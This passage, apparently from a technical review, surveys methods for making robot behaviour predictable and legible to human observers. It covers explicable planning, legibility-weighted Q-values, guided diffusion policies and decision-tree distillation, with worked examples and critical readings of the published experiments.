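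Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared their method with Robust Predictable Control and measured much lower entropy with their own, usually with equal or higher return. They call the comparison qualitative because Robust Predictable Control does not aim for a low entropy rate. They also replaced its encoder with one that passes the state through unchanged, so the result is weak evidence of which method a designer should prefer.

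### Smoother motion

Learned policies often jitter on real robots because small changes in sensor readings produce large changes in the action. A *smoothness penalty* counters this during training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, shift each recorded state by up to one step's worth of change and penalise the policy if it would then act very differently. Their penalty concentrates on the worst cases, whereas an earlier version averaged over all the data and so kept smoothing motion that was already smooth.

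The penalty was tested on three benchmark tasks, each with two learning algorithms. It made motion smoother in all six combinations and improved the return in five. On the Ant task, which rewards speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return. The researchers then tested a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, on ten runs of a fixed series of speed commands. With the penalty, the robot followed the commands about as accurately as without it, and its joints moved more smoothly and used less energy. When the commands changed abruptly and the sideways speed doubled, the robot trained without the penalty fell over, but the one trained with it kept walking.

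Removing a tremor probably makes a robot look less alarming, but it does not show people where the robot is going, and the spiral reach could be perfectly smooth. None of the experiments on entropy, information limits or smoothness tested whether people watching the robot could predict what it would do.

### Building expectations into the plan

To match people's expectations, a designer first has to find out what they are. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2019), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, did this for robots that plan. Twenty licensed drivers watched a simulated self-driving car and marked each action as explicable or not. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers used the majority answers to write a second model of the car, the one people seemed to have in mind. On two questions opinion was divided,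 so the researchers left them out. (One was whether the car should signal whenever it starts to drift from the centre of its lane.)

A learned function then estimated a plan's score from its distance to the plans that the second model would produce, and a search program looked for plans with higher scores. Ten people judged the results on 13 new driving problems. On every problem, they marked a larger share of actions as explicable in the explicable plan than in the most efficient one. In six of the problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient. For example, a car takes the same actions whether it signals before or after changing lane, but only signalling first makes sense to other drivers.

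Meeting people's expectations reduced efficiency more in a delivery task with a real robot model, a one-armed Fetch. The most efficient plan put a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. The explicable plan carried them separately, which took extra trips, and all eight explicable plans tested were less efficient than the optimal ones. Nine people again gave the explicable plans higher scores, with good reason, because a drink could spill on the device. The explicable plan was less efficient partly because it avoided this risk, which the robot's own measure of efficiency left out.

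### Explicable policy search

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. They assume that the person knows the robot's goal but may be wrong about how the world works, for example about how well a car brakes on ice. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_A(\tau)\,\|\,p_H(\tau)\right)$$

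where $p_A(\tau)$ is the probability that the robot produces the course of events $\tau$ and $p_H(\tau)$ is the probability that the person gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two match and grows as the robot does things the person thought unlikely.

Suppose the car in front stops suddenly, and an observer expects the robot car to brake with 90% probability and change lanes with 10% probability. A car that always brakes has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$, and one that always changes lanes has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. If changing lanes has a return of 10 and braking has a return of 8, always changing lanes scores higher on the objective than always braking when $\lambda$ is below about 0.9.

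Nobody can write down $p_H$ directly. It combines what the person thinks the robot will do with what they think will happen as a result, and learning the two separately is difficult. Gong and Zhang show that a single function $u(s,a)$ can carry all the information the training needs. To learn it, they show people pairs of short clips and ask which one is *more expected*. They assume that people choose the first clip with probability

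$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{\sum u(\text{first})}}{e^{\sum u(\text{first})} + e^{\sum u(\text{second})}}$$

If the first clip's total is higher by 1, people should pick it 73% of the time. The program selects the pairs for which its predictions of people's answers are least certain, and the learned $u$ then becomes an extra reward. The question's wording matters because asking which clip people *prefer* would teach the robot what they want, which is not always what they expect.

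The first tests used simulated people in four navigation scenes. In two of them, the person wrongly believed that the robot was likely to fall into a pit if it passed nearby. In the other two, the person thought ice was dangerous and sand was easy to cross, but the robot handled ice well. The published explicability scores are mostly above 90, but by definition they cannot exceed zero, so the published figures probably include the return. Subtracting the return gives the estimated departures from expectation in the table, where lower is better.

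| Scene | Return: task reward only | Return: explicable search | Departure: task reward only | Departure: explicable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 97.5 | 95.5 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Pit, second layout | 95.7 | 94.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Ice or sand; robot gets stuck in sand | 94.5 | 96.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Ice or sand; sand only costs more | 93.3 | 92.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The robot detoured around the pits, losing about 2 points. It took the expected sandy route when that was only slower, and avoided it when it would have got stuck. A rival method, which multiplied a task policy by an expectation policy, could not resolve the conflict in the scene with the sand trap and averaged −179. The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$ by hand for each scene, so these results show what is possible when it is chosen well. A designer who does not yet know where people's beliefs are wrong would find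 it harder to choose.

### When people expect the dangerous thing

Gong and Zhang's second test used real people and a simulated car on a sleety road, driving behind a car that brakes hard. Fourteen people compared clips to teach the program what they expected. The researchers excluded a fifteenth, who had failed an attention check. Twelve of the 14 thought the car would slow down effectively if it braked, which was wrong on that surface.

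The researchers then trained three policies. The one trained only on the task reward changed lanes immediately. The one trained only on people's comparisons braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. The one trained with explicable policy search braked first, as people expected, and then changed lanes. Eleven new people rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for braking in the lane and 5.0 for changing lanes immediately (p = .037).

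This evidence is encouraging but limited. The analysis treats the 33 ratings as coming from 33 people, but each person gave three, so the p-value is only a rough guide. People also rated how much they liked the behaviour and did not have to predict what the car would do next, so the study does not show that the car became easier to anticipate. The most useful result may be the policy that braked in its lane, because it shows what happens when a robot learns expectations from people who misunderstand the road.

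In this design, safety depends on the balance between $\lambda$ and the task reward. With a larger $\lambda$, the car would brake and stay in its lane. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang warn in *Safe Explicable Planning* that explicable behaviour can be unsafe, and they address the problem for robots that plan. A safety-constrained successor to explicable policy search addresses it for robots that learn. It maximises the explicability score while limiting both safety risk and how far performance may fall. The limit on safety risk is meant to hold during training as well as afterwards.

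In an invented example, people think there is an 80% chance that a robot will brake in its lane, a 15% chance that it will brake and then change lanes, and a 5% chance that it will change lanes at once. The crash risks are 8%, 2% and 1%, respectively. If the limit on crash risk is 3%, the robot cannot brake in its lane, even though people expect that most. It brakes and then changes lanes, which people expect more than an immediate lane change. How well the limit protects people depends on how accurately the crash risk is estimated, and that estimate has to come from actual road conditions, not from people's beliefs about them.

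### When the surprise means the reward is wrong

In the cases so far, the task reward was correct and the observer was mistaken. But the person surprised by the robot may also have written the reward. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start from the idea that people choose a reward because they expect it to lead to certain outcomes, such as the robot reaching a room without crossing the carpet. They describe each expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits some set of states, and call a reward *misspecified* if a policy that is optimal for it in the real world breaks any of these limits.

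In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has them the wrong way round. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. Any reward that works looks wrong to the supervisor. No single reward can satisfy both, so a program that tries to recover the supervisor's "true" reward will fail. (This depends on attaching the reward to the switches. In the example the robot cannot act after reaching an end state, so it earns nothing there. If the supervisor could reward the safe state itself, the confusion would do no harm, which is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible.)

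Their method works backwards from the reward to the expectations. It takes the person's model of the world and finds the states that *no* optimal policy would visit, which the person may want the robot to avoid. It also finds the states that *every* optimal policy would visit, which may be goals. It then looks for a policy in the real world that respects both lists. If there is none, the robot asks about a state that causes the conflict, for example whether it really needs to avoid that square, and tries again. (As printed, the condition for goals only requires the frequency of visits to be at least zero, which is always true. Anyone reproducing the method would need a small positive minimum.)

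In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an existing method, which cannot ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. Simulated users answered every question correctly. The method also had full access to the person's model of the world, which is the hardest thing to obtain in practice.

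These expectations are about outcomes, so a robot can meet them without being readable. If the robot presses the correct switch, the supervisor gets the safe state they wanted, but they will probably be alarmed until they see that result.

### Regular behaviour can still surprise people

Training for regular behaviour can conflict with training for expected behaviour. Written out in full, the explicability term in Gong and Zhang's objective rewards the policy for being random and for reaching states where an action's outcome is uncertain. It does so because the aim is to match the whole distribution of behaviour that the person expects. If people think there is a 10% chance that a car will change lanes, a car that never does so is not a perfect match.

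Training for expected behaviour can make a policy almost random, as the example of the car that faced a sudden stop shows. With $\lambda = 1$, always braking scores $8 - 0.11 = 7.9$ and always changing lanes scores $10 - 2.3 = 7.7$. But a car that randomly brakes 55% of the time and changes lanes 45% of the time scores 8.5, the highest possible. Its entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. An entropy penalty would push the policy towards one consistent choice. A designer who wants behaviour that is both regular and expected could train for expectation, fix the finished policy to its most likely action, and then check that this action is safe.

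Regularity may still help in the long run, because people can learn a robot's habits only if it behaves consistently. Someone who has watched the spiral reach twenty times will expect it the next time, but a visitor who passes the robot once will not benefit. Dragan and Srinivasa's early results on familiarity also suggest that people learn smooth, direct motion more easily than unnatural motion, so a robot with strange habits may surprise people for longer.

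The opposite mistake is to treat whatever people expect as the right behaviour. On the sleety road, the unfamiliar manoeuvre was safer than the expected one. With the drink and the electronic device, people expected the slower plan because they had noticed a risk that the robot's cost function left out. Both cases produce a low explicability score, so the score alone does not distinguish them. Before adding a penalty for surprise, a designer should therefore find out why people expected something else. If they have noticed a real risk, the designer should correct the task reward. If they are wrong about the road, the robot should keep the safer manoeuvre and make it look familiar only where that adds no danger.

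## Making an already trained policy more legible

A designer whose policy already works well may not want to retrain it, because retraining takes time and can degrade skills already tested. For the simulated aircraft, adding the observer's accuracy to the reward made training take almost five times as long. Several methods keep the policy's weights fixed and change only how the robot uses them.

The best method depends on what the policy provides. Reinforcement learning often produces Q-values, which the designer can compare to see what the robot would lose by choosing a different action. Imitation learning usually produces no Q-values, but many imitation policies build up each motion in small steps that the designer can steer.

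### Adjusting the value of each action

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, start with a robot that has several trained policies, and treat the one it is running as its intent. Before each move, the robot corrects the Q-value of every action:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \lambda \log P(\pi_R \mid a, s)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy the robot is running, $P(\pi_R \mid a, s)$ is the observer's estimated confidence in that policy after seeing action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the legibility weight. The logarithm is zero when the observer would be certain and negative otherwise, so an action loses more value the less certain it would leave the observer.

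Suppose the arm has one policy for the right-hand cup and another for the left-hand cup, and is running the right-hand policy. It can move forward, right or left. If an observer initially considers both cups equally likely, Bayes' rule gives their confidence in the right-hand cup after they see an action, based on how likely each policy was to choose that action.

| Action | Q-value | Probability, right-hand policy | Probability, left-hand policy | Observer's confidence | Corrected value, λ = 0.1 | Corrected value, λ = 0.5 |
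|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Left | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 18% | 0.11 | −0.57 |

The robot normally moves forward, from which the observer learns nothing about its goal. It switches to moving right once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.1 / \log(0.89/0.5) \approx 0.17$. If the left-hand policy hardly ever moved forward from this position, the observer could already identify the goal from a forward move, and the correction would not change the robot's action.

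The correction evaluates one action at a time. The Q-value of 0.90 is the expected return if the robot moves right once and then returns to its original policy, but the robot applies the same correction at the next step too. Without discounting, the losses add up, so five such switches reduce the expected return by 0.5. Training a policy with a legibility reward can account for those later steps.

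The formula also starts from equal priors at every step, so the robot keeps signalling after a real observer would be sure. A designer could instead carry the observer's belief forward from each step to the next. After one move to the right, the observer is 89% sure, and a second would raise that to 98%. Because this gain is smaller than the first, the robot would move right again only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.98.

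### An observer copied from the robot

The confidence term needs an observer model, and Persiani and Hellström use what they call the *mirror agent model*. The robot keeps two probabilistic models that have the same structure but may have different parameters. One describes how the robot chooses actions, and the other describes how the observer thinks it does.

This approach does not need a goal location or a measure of distance. A cleaning robot on an endless patrol has no final goal, but an observer may still want to know whether it is vacuuming or looking for spills. However, the robot needs a trained policy for each alternative the observer has in mind.

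In the first test, a robot moved on an empty 7-by-7 grid with possible goals in three corners. Under the original policies, the robot headed for a wall next to the goal and followed it. With $\lambda = 1$, it chose the wall that did not also lead to another goal. One goal had no such wall, presumably because it was in the corner between the other two, and the robot approached it through the middle of the grid.

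The second test used a deep network. The robot travelled along a tunnel 12 cells wide, moving up or down or staying in its row. It earned 1 point for each cell of its own colour and lost 10 for hitting an obstacle, which also ended the run. Persiani and Hellström trained the network on 30,000 tunnels with a single colour and then tested it in tunnels with four, which gave the observer four policies to choose between. They ran 200 episodes at each weight.

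| Legibility weight $\lambda$ | Share of available reward, own colour | Share of available reward, other colours | Tunnels finished without a crash | Modelled observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 96% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

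The robot began to avoid colours that other policies would seek, without learning anything new. Most of the gain came by $\lambda = 1$. Confidence is only 0.48, compared with 0.25 for guessing, because the observer judges from a single move and has forgotten all the earlier ones. If every move gave the average amount of evidence, an observer who remembered them would be 90% sure after about 14 moves of the original policy and about 4 at $\lambda = 1$.

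Crashes rose from about 2 in 200 tunnels to about 10 at the lowest weight Persiani and Hellström tried, so their conclusion that the losses are noticeable only at high weights holds for the reward for the robot's own colour but not for safety. The correction should not make the robot choose an obvious collision. With four policies, the robot can give up at most $\lambda \log 4$ of Q-value in one step, provided that no rival policy favours the best action more than the robot's own does. That is 0.14 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 6.9 at $\lambda = 5$, and the penalty for a collision is at least 10. The extra crashes probably came from small losses adding up over several steps, or from Q-values that were wrong in places the original policy rarely visited. One safeguard is to consider only actions whose original Q-value is close to the best, and another is to test the adjusted policy for safety as if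 it were new.

(The paper describes the robot and the observer model as always choosing the action with the highest Q-value. If the observer really expected this, any other action would have a probability of zero under the robot's own policy, and the correction would never choose it. Anyone reproducing the method needs an observer that allows for some less-than-best actions, as in the table of the arm's choices.)

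In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2022), Persiani and Hellström reprint the tunnel results, so the two papers count as one experiment. They state more plainly than in the earlier paper that legibility trades off against performance. They also report a user study of a related method, in which the robot describes its plan in words, starting with the most informative actions. People guessed its intention much sooner than when it listed the actions from first to last or last to first. People did not judge the adjusted motion in either the grid or the tunnel.

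The nearest evidence from people comes from Liu and colleagues' shared-control arm, which also adds a legibility term to a task value before each action. In their simulation, the term made it much easier for people to identify the goal the robot had inferred. The task value was a simple distance, not the output of a trained network. Their robot also considers only directions within a cone around the most direct one, which limits how far it can stray.

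The two legibility terms behave differently once the goal is clear. When the observer's confidence goes from 99% to 99.9%, Liu and colleagues' term, the logarithm of a ratio, rises by 2.3, while Persiani and Hellström's rises by only 0.009. Liu and colleagues' term therefore keeps rewarding exaggeration that the observer no longer needs, and a weight chosen for one term will not suit the other.

### Steering motion as the policy generates it

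A person demonstrating a reach for the right-hand cup may go straight one time and swing wide the next. A network that predicts a single motion would average the two. *Diffusion policies* avoid this by learning to produce any of the demonstrated motions. During training, the designer adds random noise to demonstrated actions and trains a network to predict the noise. To generate a new motion, the robot starts with a short sequence of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the sequence and the robot subtracts part of that estimate, repeating these steps until a usable sequence of actions remains. The robot carries out some of those actions and then generates the next sequence.

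If the network also receives a goal, its noise estimate depends on that goal. *Legibility Diffuser*, a method by Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024), uses this to steer the motion away from a rival goal. At each denoising step, the robot asks for three estimates and combines them:

$$\bar\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\epsilon(g^-) - (1-\alpha)w\,\epsilon(\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon(g^*)$ is the noise estimate for the true goal, $\epsilon(g^-)$ is the estimate for the rival goal, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ is the estimate with the goal left blank. The guidance weight $w$ sets the strength of the steering, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that steering pushes away from the rival goal.

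In an invented example, take the sideways position of one point on the path, and let $w = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. The estimates are −0.3 for the right-hand cup, +0.1 for the left-hand cup and −0.1 for no goal. The combination is

$$3(-0.3) - 1.8(0.1) - 0.2(-0.1) = -1.06$$

The robot subtracts the noise, so a negative estimate moves the point to the right. The guided step is about three and a half times as large as the ordinary one. If all three estimates for the *forward* position are −0.5, their combination is also −0.5, and the forward step does not change, because guidance exaggerates only what distinguishes the two goals.

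This method needs no legibility labels, cost function or extra training for legibility. The policy must take a goal as input, and it needs some training with the goal left blank unless $\alpha = 1$, which removes the last term. The robot also needs access to the rival goal while it is moving.

Strong guidance can push the arm into positions that no demonstration covered, and Bronars and colleagues found that it often could not recover. They therefore reduced the guidance weight $w$ each time the robot generated a new sequence. On the real arm, $w$ started at 5 and halved each time, so the guidance was strong early, when observers need the information, and weak near the block. Without this decay, success rates fell as $w$ rose.

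In the main test, the arm reached for one of two neighbouring blocks, with 200 human demonstrations in simulation and 100 for the real arm. The legibility score adds up the arm's distance from the wrong block, giving early distances more weight, and rescales the total so that the least and most legible demonstrations score 0 and 1. In simulation, guidance raised the score from 0.77 to 1.14, and every reach succeeded with or without it. On the real arm, guidance raised the score from 0.42 to 0.68, and 97% of reaches succeeded with or without it. A score above 1 suggests that the motion was more legible than the clearest demonstration, but the total also grows when the arm takes more steps, so slower motion may explain part of the score. No people watched the motions to predict which block the arm would reach for.

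In a simulated kitchen, the method's success depended on the order in which the demonstrators moved objects. The robot had to move five of seven objects, four of which also belonged to the rival goal. To be legible, it should have moved the fifth early. When that object came first in the demonstrations, guidance raised the legibility score from 0.67 to 0.86. When it came sixth, the score rose only from 0.22 to 0.26, because the demonstrators always worked in the same order and guidance could not produce a different one. A robot that went to the object first would have scored 0.73.

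### Signalling only in ambiguous scenes

Legibility Diffuser steers away from the rival goal even when the goals are far apart and a direct motion would be clear. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, add a way to switch. They work in four stages:

1. Train an ordinary diffusion policy of about 70 million parameters on 200 demonstrations, then freeze it.
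2. Train a small network of 26,000 parameters to summarise where the goals lie relative to each other, using 5,000 random layouts.
3. Train two further networks of about a million parameters each. One learns from the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient 20%.
4. While the robot is running, use a geometric test to choose which of these two networks to apply.

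The chosen small network rescales and shifts the activations $h$ in the middle layer of the large, frozen policy, replacing them with $\gamma \odot h + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the small network's outputs and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Because the large policy stays fixed, the small network only has to learn how a legible or efficient reach differs from an ordinary one, so 40 demonstrations were enough for each style.

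In principle, a scene is ambiguous if the robot's most efficient path would leave an observer only slightly more confident in the true goal than in another goal. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues approximate this test with an ellipse that stretches from the robot to just past the true goal. If another goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible style. Otherwise, it uses the efficient one.

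In this example, the two cups are at (3, 10) and (−3, 10), and the hand is at (0, 0), heading for the right-hand cup. One focus of the ellipse is always at the hand. The other is at (3.6, 12), just past the right-hand cup, and the ellipse contains every point whose distances to the two foci add up to 18 or less. For the left-hand cup, the distances add up to 17.3, so the scene counts as ambiguous. If that cup were at (−8, 10), they would add up to 24.6 and the arm would reach directly. The observer formula from earlier, with $b = 1$, also gives a less certain observer in the first scene. After 3 units of a straight reach, the observer would be 66% sure of the right-hand cup in the first scene and 83% sure in the second.

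The ellipse takes very little computation, but it doesn't account for obstacles, the observer's viewpoint or anything the observer already knows. Someone sitting far to one side might see the two cups almost in line and need help even when the cups are well apart. A designer who has an observer model could use the model's confidence instead of the ellipse.

Jacquet Crétides and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. They measured separation, using the distance-based score from Legibility Diffuser, and efficiency, which is higher for shorter paths. They rescaled both to the range of the demonstrations.

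| Method | Separation, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Separation, clear scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Guidance away from the rival goal | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Added networks with a switch | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the new method is a compromise between the other two and not clearly better. A robot that used guidance on 49% of its reaches and the plain policy on the rest would average 0.70 for separation and 0.41 for efficiency, almost the same as the new method. A lower guidance weight might also have given similar results. The original code for Legibility Diffuser was not available, so Jacquet Crétides and colleagues rebuilt it and used one fixed setting that seemed to reproduce its published behaviour.

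The gain in clear scenes is more convincing. The robot took shorter paths there than the plain policy did, because it applied the network trained on efficient demonstrations. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the switch from that of the added networks. Turning guidance off whenever the ellipse was empty would have raised the rival method's efficiency in clear scenes from 0.31 to 0.65 without new training.

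Results for a wheeled robot driving to one of two goals were similar, and every method reached the right goal in at least 98% of runs. The policy also ran on a real arm, where generating a motion took about 5 seconds on average. Little of that time came from the added networks, but 5 seconds is too long for a robot that has to change its signal as a pedestrian approaches. There was no user study, so we don't know whether people read the new motions sooner.

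A designer who can train a new policy can make its legibility adjustable. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, train a diffusion model with a setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous motion to +1 for legible motion. At +1, its computed legibility roughly matched that of Legibility Diffuser, but they did not test it on people either. They describe 0 as giving the most predictable motion, but 0 selects the middle of a ranking by legibility. A straight reach falls there only if the training paths are suitably balanced on either side of it.

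### Large vision-language-action models

Many newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They are expensive to train, so methods that leave their weights alone are especially attractive. No published work appears to have steered one for legibility, although researchers have steered them in other ways. (The word "intent" can mislead here. Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Act with Intent*, train part of such a model to represent the purpose of its next movements. This raised task success, but it does not aim to show the purpose to anyone watching.)

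*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) made the alteration more selective. Its method fits a linear formula that uses the activations to estimate some property of the coming behaviour, such as how high the robot will lift an object. When the estimate falls outside the desired range, the method makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the estimate back into range.

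On a real robot, this approach raised the share of runs in which the arm picked up a coffee-filled mug by its handle from 14% to 74%, while rewording the instruction alone gave 46%. The approach added about 1% to the computing time. It might also produce legible reaches, since a sideways swing is a measurable property too. But the right direction for the swing depends on where the rival object is, so the designer would need labelled examples from many layouts.

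The same experiments show a weakness in what looks like the easiest method, generating many motions and carrying out the clearest. When Buurmeijer and colleagues wanted unusually high or low lifts in simulation, they let the model propose up to 100 motions at a time and chose one that met the limit, if any did. Fewer than 10% of runs met the limit. Choosing among a model's proposals will not produce a wide swing if the model almost never proposes one.

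*VLS* (2026) steers the denoising process with reward functions that a second model generates for the task, based on the scene. It is meant to help pretrained policies succeed in unfamiliar scenes. Distance from a rival object could serve as such a reward, but this is untested.

The robot in *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sometimes began to hand over a tool before the person was ready, a signal that people could easily misread. The model generates its actions in short blocks. Some blocks in the training data began while the robot was waiting and ended during a handover, so the model learned to start moving too early. The remedy is to generate several blocks, favour those that stay near the usual waiting position, and pull the arm gently back towards it.

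Sixteen people assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One was unsteered and replanned after every 4 actions, while the other was steered and replanned after every 12. The steered version finished sooner and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. It also bumped people's hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per session compared with 0.06, perhaps because it replanned less often. The study did not test whether people could tell sooner what the robot was about to do.

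## Learning policies whose rules people can read

Steering a trained policy changes how the robot moves but leaves its decision rule buried in a network. The alternative is to give the robot a rule that people can read, so they can work out in advance what it will do. A readable mechanism does not guarantee readable behaviour, but it offers another way to predict a robot. Here is such a rule for a delivery robot in a corridor:

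1. If a person is within 1.2 m, stop.
2. Otherwise, if a person is approaching within 3 m, keep right and slow to 0.3 m/s.
3. Otherwise, if something blocks the way, steer towards the wider gap.
4. Otherwise, drive towards the goal at 0.8 m/s.

A supervisor who reads these lines knows how the robot will treat someone walking towards it from 2 m away. The supervisor can also find a fault without switching the robot on. For example, someone standing still beside its path 1.3 m away is neither close enough for line 1 nor approaching, so the robot will drive past them at full speed.

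The list is a small *decision tree*, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

### Distilling a network into a tree

The usual way to get a tree that performs well is to train a network first and then fit a tree that copies it. This is called *distillation*, with the network as teacher and the tree as student. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the procedure:

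1. Run the robot with the teacher, and record each state and the teacher's action.
2. Fit a tree to these examples. The fitting program finds the test that best separates the teacher's actions, such as whether a person is within 1.2 m, and then does the same on each side of that test.
3. Run the robot with the tree. For each state it reaches, record the action the teacher would have chosen there.
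4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

Step 3 is included because the tree, like any cloned policy, makes mistakes that take the robot into states missing from the first recording. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and found that training on states the student reached worked better than behaviour cloning, which stops after step 2.

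Some mistakes matter much more than others, so the procedure can also weight each example by

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the teacher's expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is its Q-value for action $a$. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action. In an invented example, an empty corridor has a value of 10 and the worst action there, stopping for no reason, has a Q-value of 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. With a person 1 m ahead, the value is 9 and driving on has a Q-value of −19, so the weight is 28. One mistake near the person now counts as much as 56 in the empty corridor, and a tree with room for only a few tests will use them where people are close. The weighting requires a teacher with Q-values and a finite list of actions, which rules out many policies that output continuous motor commands.

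The student can also be a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that imitated the network as closely as possible. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new tracks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes trees that people can edit by hand. Changing 1.2 m to 1.5 m in the corridor rule takes seconds, while making the same change to a network would probably require retraining.

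### Training a tree directly

An ordinary tree is hard to train by reinforcement learning because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action, so the learning algorithm gets no hint about which way to move it. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gets round this with soft tests. For a distance $x$ and a threshold $c$, the "closer than $c$" branch gets the weight

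$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(c - x)}}$$

With $c = 1.2$ m and $\alpha = 5$, when a person is 1.0 m away, that branch gets a weight of 0.73 and the other gets 0.27. A small change in $c$ now changes the policy only slightly, so the methods that train networks can also train the tree. After training, the designer replaces each soft test with a hard one. The hardened tree can act differently from the soft one, so it is the version to evaluate.

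A directly trained tree is the robot's actual policy, and so is a distilled tree if the designer installs it in the robot. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, people may read a rule that the robot does not always follow.

### What the shorter rule costs

Kohler and colleagues' student policies almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but the average student fell short on simulated walking robots and Atari games. Several small policies solved Pong, which has 20 numbers in its state, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The best compromise between simplicity and score was a tree in Pong and a small network in a lunar landing task, so trees are not always the right choice.

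*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled policies from three standard learning algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) into trees and into logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features. The table shows how much of the original policy's return each distilled policy kept. It leaves out A2C on the two Atari games because that policy only ever took one action.

| Task and original algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
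|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 103% | 107% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 99% | 91% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 82% | 99% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 46% | 198% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55% | 45% |

The trees did well on the games but lost between a fifth and a half of the return on the lander. One possible reason is that ReShap trains only on states the teacher visits, so the tree gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

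The lander also shows why agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of quality. The DQN tree chose the teacher's action in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned less than a quarter as much reward. A few wrong actions close to the ground can lower the reward more than many wrong actions high above it. Weighting by $w(s)$ addresses this problem.

The returns in the tree column come from the full trees, but the printed trees are cut to three levels so that people can read them. The results therefore do not show that a tree short enough to read performs as well as the full one.

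### Can people work out the action?

Kohler and colleagues distinguish the effort of working out a single action from the effort of reading the whole policy. In a full decision tree ten levels deep, for example, working out one action takes ten tests, but the whole tree contains 1,023. They rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, then estimated the effort of working out an action by its computing time and the effort of reading the policy by the size of the program. Trees took less computing time than networks, but some networks were smaller programs than trees with a similar number of parameters.

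Both numbers are proxies used to avoid the expense of human studies. The ReShap paper credits Kohler and colleagues with the protocol for its human test, in which participants infer actions from a rule, but the evaluation by Kohler's team involved no participants.

The 2019 work on soft trees did ask people to use the rules. Participants worked through five prompts significantly faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a small network, and rated both easier to use and interpret (p < .0001 for each). This is good evidence that people can follow a short tree on paper, at least when someone gives them the inputs.

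In the ReShap study, 50 people saw four Ms. Pac-Man states with a decision tree and named the action the tree would select in each. One question gave the values 6,893 for feature 12, 765 for feature 4 and 6,188 for feature 2. The features come from a neural network and have no known meaning, and their values can't be read off the game screen, so the task was to compare the given numbers with the tree's thresholds.

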